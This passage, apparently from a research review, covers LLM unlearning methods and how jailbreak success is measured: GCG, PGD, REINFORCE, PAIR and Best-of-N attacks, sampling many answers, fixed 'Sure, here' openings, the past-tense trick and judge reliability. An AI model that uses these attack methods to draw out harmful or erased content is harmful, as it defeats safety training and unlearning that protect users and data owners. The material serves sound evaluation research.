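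At 95 percent confidence, each bound has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so two or three of the 55 questions may have bounds that fail. For 95 percent confidence that all 55 bounds hold, a tester can divide *α* by 55, which raises the bound for 1,024 clean answers from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Each bound also applies only to the next answer. Even the 0.3 percent bound allows a 95 percent chance of at least one leak in the next 1,024 answers.

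### Making the answers less varied

The same paper proposes a remedy. If sampling brings out the secret because the model's answers vary, training can reduce the variation on the questions to be forgotten. The measure of variation is entropy, *H* = −Σ *q* log *q*, where the *q* are the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69. If one has a probability of 99 percent, the entropy is 0.06. The training objective becomes

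$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}+\lambda_f\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[H]+\lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[H],\qquad \lambda_f>0>\lambda_r$$

The first term can be any existing unlearning method. The team used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the known answer less likely. The second term lowers entropy on the material to forget, and the third keeps answers to other questions varied. Another rule switches the model to greedy decoding whenever its average confidence in an answer exceeds a threshold.

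In the team's tests on TOFU, a stronger entropy term brought the variation in leakage close to zero and reduced general ability only slightly. But the remedy depends on the first term, because if the most probable answer is still the secret, low entropy makes the model reveal it every time. The switch to greedy decoding also protects a model only when its developer runs it, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can turn greedy decoding off.

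### Model collapse as a method

NPO and most other methods train on the answers that the developer wants removed. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), with Schwinn and Günnemann as joint supervisors, found that this training can reveal those answers. When they turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice questions, NPO had often made the correct option the least likely. An attacker could recover the answer by picking the option with the lowest probability.

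Their own method, presented at ICLR 2026, relies on model collapse, the loss of variety in a model that trains repeatedly on its own output. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 10 percent of the time, and the next round of training uses ten sampled answers. That answer has a 35 percent chance of being missing from the ten. If it is missing, a model fitted exactly to those ten would never give it again.

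Partial model collapse (PMC) causes this loss only on chosen questions. The model generates several answers to a question, a rule selects one, and training makes the selected answer more likely. Answer *xᵢ* is selected with probability

$$\Pr(x_i)=\frac{e^{r(x_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r(x_j)/\tau}}$$

where the reward *r* runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the less an answer overlaps with the model's original one. With *τ* = 1, an answer with reward 0.9 is twice as likely to be selected as one with reward 0.2, and a smaller *τ* sharpens the preference. Ordinary training on other questions preserves the rest of the model's knowledge. The team proved that repeated rounds push the reward to its maximum, provided the original model sometimes gives an answer with that reward and the training makes no sampling or fitting errors.

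PMC does not need the developer to supply the secret answer, which helps when the original data is unavailable. Its reward still depends on the secret indirectly, because it compares new answers with the model's original answer, which usually contains the secret.

On TOFU, Scholten and colleagues drew 100 answers per question and scored the worst one. PMC leaked much less than the methods that train on the secret answer. Training a model to say "I don't know" also worked well, but when they supplied the first words of the reply, the model revealed much of the secret. PMC withstood that test too, though its answers were sometimes refusals, made-up answers or gibberish. They offer no formal guarantee and left adversarial attacks and retraining on the forgotten material to later work, so it is unclear how well PMC would resist Schwinn's own embedding-space attack.

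### An outside test

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tested both of these methods on TOFU with a small Llama 3.2 model. They object that the probabilistic framework looks at single answers, while a determined user asks again and again. Their measure is the chance of at least one leak in *k* answers. If *c* of *n* sampled answers leak, they estimate it as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

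With 5 leaks among 200 answers, the estimated chance of at least one leak is 2.5 percent for one attempt and 99.4 percent for 128. The objection is fair, but for yes-or-no leaks a tester can convert the framework's bound *p* for one attempt into a bound for *k* attempts with the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A second model decided whether each answer implied the reference answer. The last column shows how often the models correctly answered questions about authors they were supposed to remember.

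| Model | Leak in 1 answer | Leak in 128 answers | Correct on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% | 36.9% |
| Retrained without the data | 16.9% | 62.2% | 38.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| NPO with entropy term | 24.6% | 76.4% | 37.7% |
| PMC | 1.0% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% | 39.7% |

In this test, the model leaked slightly more with the entropy term than without it. The test was harsher than the original because it allowed even the rarest tokens, and its description does not mention the switch to greedy decoding. PMC held up well but lost about a third of its accuracy on the retained authors, a larger loss than its developers had found.

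Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, RULE, samples from the model during training, collects the answers that leak and trains against them. It did much less well on real BBC news articles, where the worst of 128 answers had a word-overlap score of 0.68, compared with 0.94 for NPO.

The retrained model had never seen the authors in question, yet it "leaked" on 62.2 percent of questions when given 128 attempts. Some answers, such as an author's field, are easy to guess, and the model that judged the answers may have counted some wrong ones as correct. Zero leakage is therefore the wrong target for anyone who wants a model to behave as if it had never seen the data. At 128 attempts, NPO removed a little over half of the leakage above the retrained model's rate.

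PMC and RULE leak far less than a model that never learned the facts. That is good if the aim is to suppress answers, but it is not the same as ignorance. The Harry Potter tests have no such baseline because the researchers had no copy of Llama 2 trained without the books. Some of the answers recovered by sampling may also be guesses.

### Leaving the material out of training

Developers can also keep the material out of the training data, so that there is nothing to remove later. Two recent studies, neither of which involved Schwinn, tested this approach on models trained from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stronger filter removed 8 to 9 percent of documents. Adding a classifier to spare harmless biology texts took less than 1 percent as much computation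 as training.

The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand. Circuit breakers quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the filtered models were unaffected. An attack on the models' internal vectors raised their multiple-choice scores. But it failed when the models had to rate each answer separately, so the team suspects it improved their guessing rather than uncovering knowledge.

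Filtering can't stop a model from using information that a user puts in the prompt. Adding circuit breakers helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and information in the prompt together. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not very much. They expect an attacker to have more trouble obtaining good training material, since the harmless stand-in they used cost its makers more than $200,000.

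In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although the largest model was still tiny by current standards.

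They also compared filtering with RMU, a leading unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal vectors on the unwanted topic. An attacker fine-tuning on medical text needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the token-filtered model's ability as to restore the RMU model's. But filtering has to happen before training, so it can't be used to meet an erasure request that arrives after a model's release.

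## Measuring how often an attack succeeds

The number of answers a tester samples affects how much an unlearned model appears to leak. It also affects an attack's success rate, as do several other choices that papers often leave out. Schwinn co-wrote two position papers on this problem in early 2025. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have taken on questions too vague to measure. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examine each step of an evaluation for the errors it adds.

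Such errors may last longer in language model research than they did in image research, where outsiders broke more than 50 published defences. Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer retests of language models because attacks on them need far more computation.

### The number of requests

The usual collections of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 each, and researchers often test only part of one. If an attack works on 75 of 150 requests, the estimated success rate is 50 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 41.7 to 58.3 percent. Halving its width takes about four times as many requests. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation assumes the requests are a random sample of everything an attacker might ask, and they are not.

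Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues applied this reasoning to a well-known 2024 result from OpenAI, which reported that its reasoning model o1 was better than existing models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. They used OpenAI's graph to estimate the results on two public test sets and compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The p-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

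| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 313 harmful requests, safe answers according to an automatic judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| The same requests, safe answers according to people | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| 250 harmless requests, answered | 92.8% | 88.8% | 0.12 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant, and it disappears when people grade the answers. The team still accepts OpenAI's conclusion because OpenAI's larger private test sets support it. The team's calculation also does not account for both models receiving the same requests. Comparing the models request by request might detect a smaller difference, but it would require the individual results.

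### The set-up and the cost

Two groups can run the same attack on the same model and get different results. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran GCG, the gradient-guided text attack, on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They varied the text that the software wraps around a user's message, the filter for forbidden tokens and the numerical precision of the weights. Across versions that a careful researcher might choose, the success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent. When they left out the system prompt, it fell to 47 percent.

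They used 100 requests and gave no confidence intervals. Their reference version reached a success rate of 77 percent, for which the interval runs from about 68 to 85 percent. Using the same requests each time makes the comparison more precise than that, but the smallest differences in the range are probably due to chance.

Some errors make a model look safer than it is. Llama 2 begins every reply with a whitespace token. When the attack software ignored that token, GCG succeeded on 63 percent of requests after 250 steps, compared with 91 percent when the software handled it correctly.

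Other errors make an attack look better than it is. GCG searches over tokens, but a user types characters, and some token sequences can't result from any typed text. In their paper on *AdversariaLLM*, a software toolbox that Schwinn co-developed, Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025) checked 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs. Their filter caught 2 percent more of these impossible sequences than existing filters, and this affected 94 percent of the runs.

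Attacks also differ in how much computation they use. With its default settings, GCG needs about 256,000 passes through the model per request, while PAIR, which has a second model rewrite the request, needs up to 60,000. Their final success rates alone are therefore a poor guide to which attack is better. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues recommend fixing either the amount of computation or the success rate and comparing attacks on the other. GCG reaches high success rates with far fewer steps than its default, so the default makes it look less efficient than it is.

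Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this computation in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*. Schwinn is a colleague of theirs but not an author. Their attack, PGD, searches over weighted mixtures of tokens, where the gradient is a good guide, and gradually turns the mixtures back into real text. PGD took as little as a tenth of the time GCG took to make the desired reply equally probable. They attacked 25 requests at once and divided the time among them. But after 60 seconds per request, PGD had worked on 87 percent of requests to Vicuna and GCG on 83 percent, which is no clear difference on a test of about 100 requests.

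### The attack's objective

Most of these attacks try to force the model to begin with a fixed opening, usually one that starts "Sure, here". That opening is a poor proxy for harm, because the model can produce it and then continue harmlessly. In an example from *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025), GCG raised the probability of the opening above 60 percent, but the model still gave a harmless answer.

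The fixed opening also favours some models over others. A model that would naturally agree in different words is harder to push into using this opening, so it seems more robust than it is. When Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues measured how likely models were to begin a harmless blog post with "Sure, here's", models with circuit breakers or continuous adversarial training assigned the phrase an extremely low probability. Their training data probably contained harmful replies with similar openings, so the training may have partly taught them to avoid the phrase.

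The REINFORCE attack, also developed by Schwinn's colleagues without him, searches for a prompt that makes the model's answers more harmful on average, rather than one that produces a fixed opening. It samples answers during the search and has a judge model score how harmful they are. Geisler and colleagues report that this roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 2 and Llama 3. On Llama 3 with circuit breakers, the rate rose from 2 to 50 percent.

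A later study found much lower rates for the same attack on the same defence. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured a success rate of 4 percent when they drew one answer per request, and 13 percent when they drew 50 and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful. They used half as many search steps and graded answers with StrongREJECT, a judge model with a strict definition of harm. Either choice could explain part of the difference, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

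### The number of answers

Attacks such as GCG usually spend nearly all their computation on finding one prompt and then test a single greedy answer. Beyer, Schwinn and two colleagues asked how much an attacker gains by drawing more answers. They ran five text attacks on four models, using 100 requests from the standard HarmBench collection. With the same amount of computation, drawing more answers raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. An attacker could also match the original success rate with as little as a hundredth of the computation, because one GCG search step uses about as much computation as drawing 90 answers.

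The table gives their results for GCG. The corrected columns allow for answers that the judge wrongly called harmful.

| Model | One answer | One answer, corrected | Any of 50 answers | Any of 50, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 20% | 73% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 25% | 65% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 2% | 12% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after it starts to comply | 6% | 5% | 37% | 35% |

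Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when each model gives one answer per request and less safe when each gives 50, but with 100 requests, these gaps of 7 or 8 points could be chance. The REINFORCE attack gives better evidence that the number of answers affects such comparisons. With one answer, it worked on 37 percent of requests for both models, but with 50 it worked on 84 percent for Gemma and 68 percent for Llama 3.1.

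The results also show why extrapolating from an average success rate is unreliable. If every request to the circuit-breaker model had a 3 percent chance of success per answer, 78 percent of requests would succeed at least once in 50 answers. The actual figure is 12 percent, because the model complies fairly often with a few requests and almost never with the rest.

Some models give harmful answers without any attack. Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer to 12 percent of the team's plain requests on one attempt, and to 71 percent on at least one of 1,000 attempts. Searching for a better prompt mainly reduced refusals. The answers that complied were usually no more harmful at the end of the search than at the start.

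More answers also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless answers 39 percent of the time. To check this, two people graded 400 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. They agreed with the judge on 59 percent of the single greedy answers and 54 percent of the answers from requests with only one flagged answer.

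The corrected figures in the table imply that the judge was right about 79 percent of the time, not 59 percent as this check found. At 59 percent, GCG's success rate with one answer on Llama 3.1 would be 19 percent rather than 25. The correction for 50 answers is small because a broken request usually has several flagged answers, and only one of them has to be harmful. This reasoning holds only if the judge's mistakes on the same request are largely independent.

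### The reliability of judges

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues compared two popular judges, StrongREJECT and HarmBench's, on 5.27 million answers from 25 models under ten attacks. The measured success rates differed between the judges by up to 25 percentage points depending on the attack, and by up to 24 depending on the model. Changing the judge can therefore change which of two defences looks better. The team had no human labels for these answers, so the comparison doesn't show which judge is more accurate.

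*A Coin Flip for Safety*, for which Schwinn is the corresponding author, supplies such labels. The team tested 100 HarmBench requests on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five methods: plain requests, GCG, REINFORCE, PAIR and Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request. People then rated 6,642 of the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful, whether or not the information was correct. The researchers rated 2,370 answers themselves and hired labellers for the rest. They checked 90 of the hired labellers' ratings and agreed with 95 percent of them.

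The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers (78 percent) and 5,205 harmless ones (22 percent). The percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22 percent of the 6,642 answers. The counts are probably right, because the paper also says that answers become scarcer as the rating rises. StrongREJECT was therefore wrong about nearly four in five of the answers in this collection, although the collection doesn't represent all attacks equally.

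The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Accuracy varied with both the attack and the model. On plain requests, HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45 percent of Llama 3.1's answers and 58 percent of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. For Llama 3.1, a judge called JailJudge had an AUC of 0.64 on answers obtained with GCG and 0.48 on those from REINFORCE, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Combining judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests nearly all of them made the same mistake, which is a reason to doubt that their mistakes are independent.

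The comparison with a coin flip applies only to answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, because people labelled no others. That excludes most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so the judges' accuracy on all answers is probably higher. The test still shows that judges are bad at checking each other's positive verdicts, which matters because a success rate counts those verdicts.

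To correct a success rate, the team multiplies it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful:

$$\text{corrected rate}=\text{reported rate}\times\text{precision}$$

If a paper reports an 80 percent success rate but only half of the answers the judge flags are actually harmful (a precision of 50 percent), the corrected rate is 40 percent. In one of the team's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. Collecting three flagged answers per request raises the chance that at least one is harmful from 50 to 87.5 percent, if the judge's mistakes are independent, and the corrected rate then rises from 40 to 70 percent.

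The correction removes false alarms but can't account for harmful answers that the judge missed, because nobody labelled the answers it didn't flag. If the judge in the example with one answer per request also missed a fifth of the harmful answers, the true rate would be 50 percent rather than 40.

### The group's earlier results

These standards also weaken some of the group's own results. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues list Xhonneux and colleagues' study of continuous adversarial training among those with too few requests. It used 40 requests per attack, so even if none succeeded, the two-sided confidence interval for the success rate would extend to 8.8 percent.

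This objection does not apply to the largest gains. CAT reduced GCG's successes on Mistral from 35 of 40 requests to 7, a drop far larger than chance could explain. The fall in PAIR's successes on Gemma from 11 to 6 could easily be chance. A larger test would still have the problem with the fixed opening, however. GCG is designed to force the kind of phrase that CAT trains models to avoid, so GCG's low success rates may overstate how well CAT protects against other attacks. PAIR doesn't depend on that phrase in the same way, which may be why CAT gave some models little protection against it.

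The circuit-breaker retest had the opposite problem, because its method favoured the attacker. The NeurIPS version of *Soft Prompt Threats* reports a 100 percent success rate, but it counts a request as broken if any of 20 attempts worked. Under that rule, a judge that wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless answers would call 64 percent of requests broken even if the attack never worked. John Hughes and colleagues have found that judges make more such mistakes on circuit-breaker models than on undefended ones. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but only a very poor judge would produce it from false alarms alone, so the retest's main conclusion probably holds.

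### Remedies and objections

*AdversariaLLM* addresses the technical errors. It provides 12 attacks and, in a companion package, 13 judges, with corrected handling of tokens and templates. It records the number of model calls, the time and the computation separately for finding a prompt and for sampling answers. Researchers can also test several answers at every step of an attack. Shared tools make results comparable, but the judges can still be inaccurate.

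To address the unreliability of judges, *A Coin Flip for Safety* introduces ReliableBench, the 41 of its 100 requests on which judges were most accurate. Their average accuracy is 70 percent on these requests and 57 percent on the full set, though another passage in the paper gives the latter as 53 percent. Some of the gain may be luck, because the team chose the requests using the same labels it used to measure accuracy. Forty-one requests is also a small sample.

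Schwinn and colleagues would avoid judges wherever possible. Researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use a slur, which software can check far more easily than harm in general. Or developers could train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a hidden trigger. Researchers would then know that a successful input exists, so they could clearly attribute any failure to the attack. Schwinn and colleagues also suggest measuring how much an attack raises the probability of an agreed reply, such as a compliant opening. This conflicts with the other position paper's criticism of fixed openings, unless researchers use the measure only to compare search methods and not to call a model safe.

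Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that simple tests may miss real dangers. People, not algorithms, discovered that many models comply with a harmful request when it is put in the past tense. Real attackers also face whole systems with input and output filters. The team promised to re-examine its arguments a year or more after publication and invited critics to take part.

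Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues also give the arguments against their own position. Small test sets make research faster, let groups with little computing power take part, and are enough when an effect is large. For example, an attack that works on all of 50 requests has a confidence interval of 93 to 100 percent for its success rate. As a compromise, they suggest using a small fixed subset to try out ideas and the full set for the main claims.

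Another reply is that judges keep improving and that no definition of harm will settle every case. Better judges still need checking on each new attack and defence. The team suggests grading about 100 answers by hand, which is feasible but imprecise. If 50 of 100 flagged answers are harmful and the reported success rate is 80 percent, the true rate could be anywhere from 32 to 48 percent.

Machine learning has often advanced with flawed measures. Image generators, for example, improved quickly even though researchers criticised the standard metrics. The comparison is weaker for security, because an attacker looks for exactly the cases that a test misses. Defences for image models are a closer precedent, and most of the progress reported there disappeared when researchers retested the defences.
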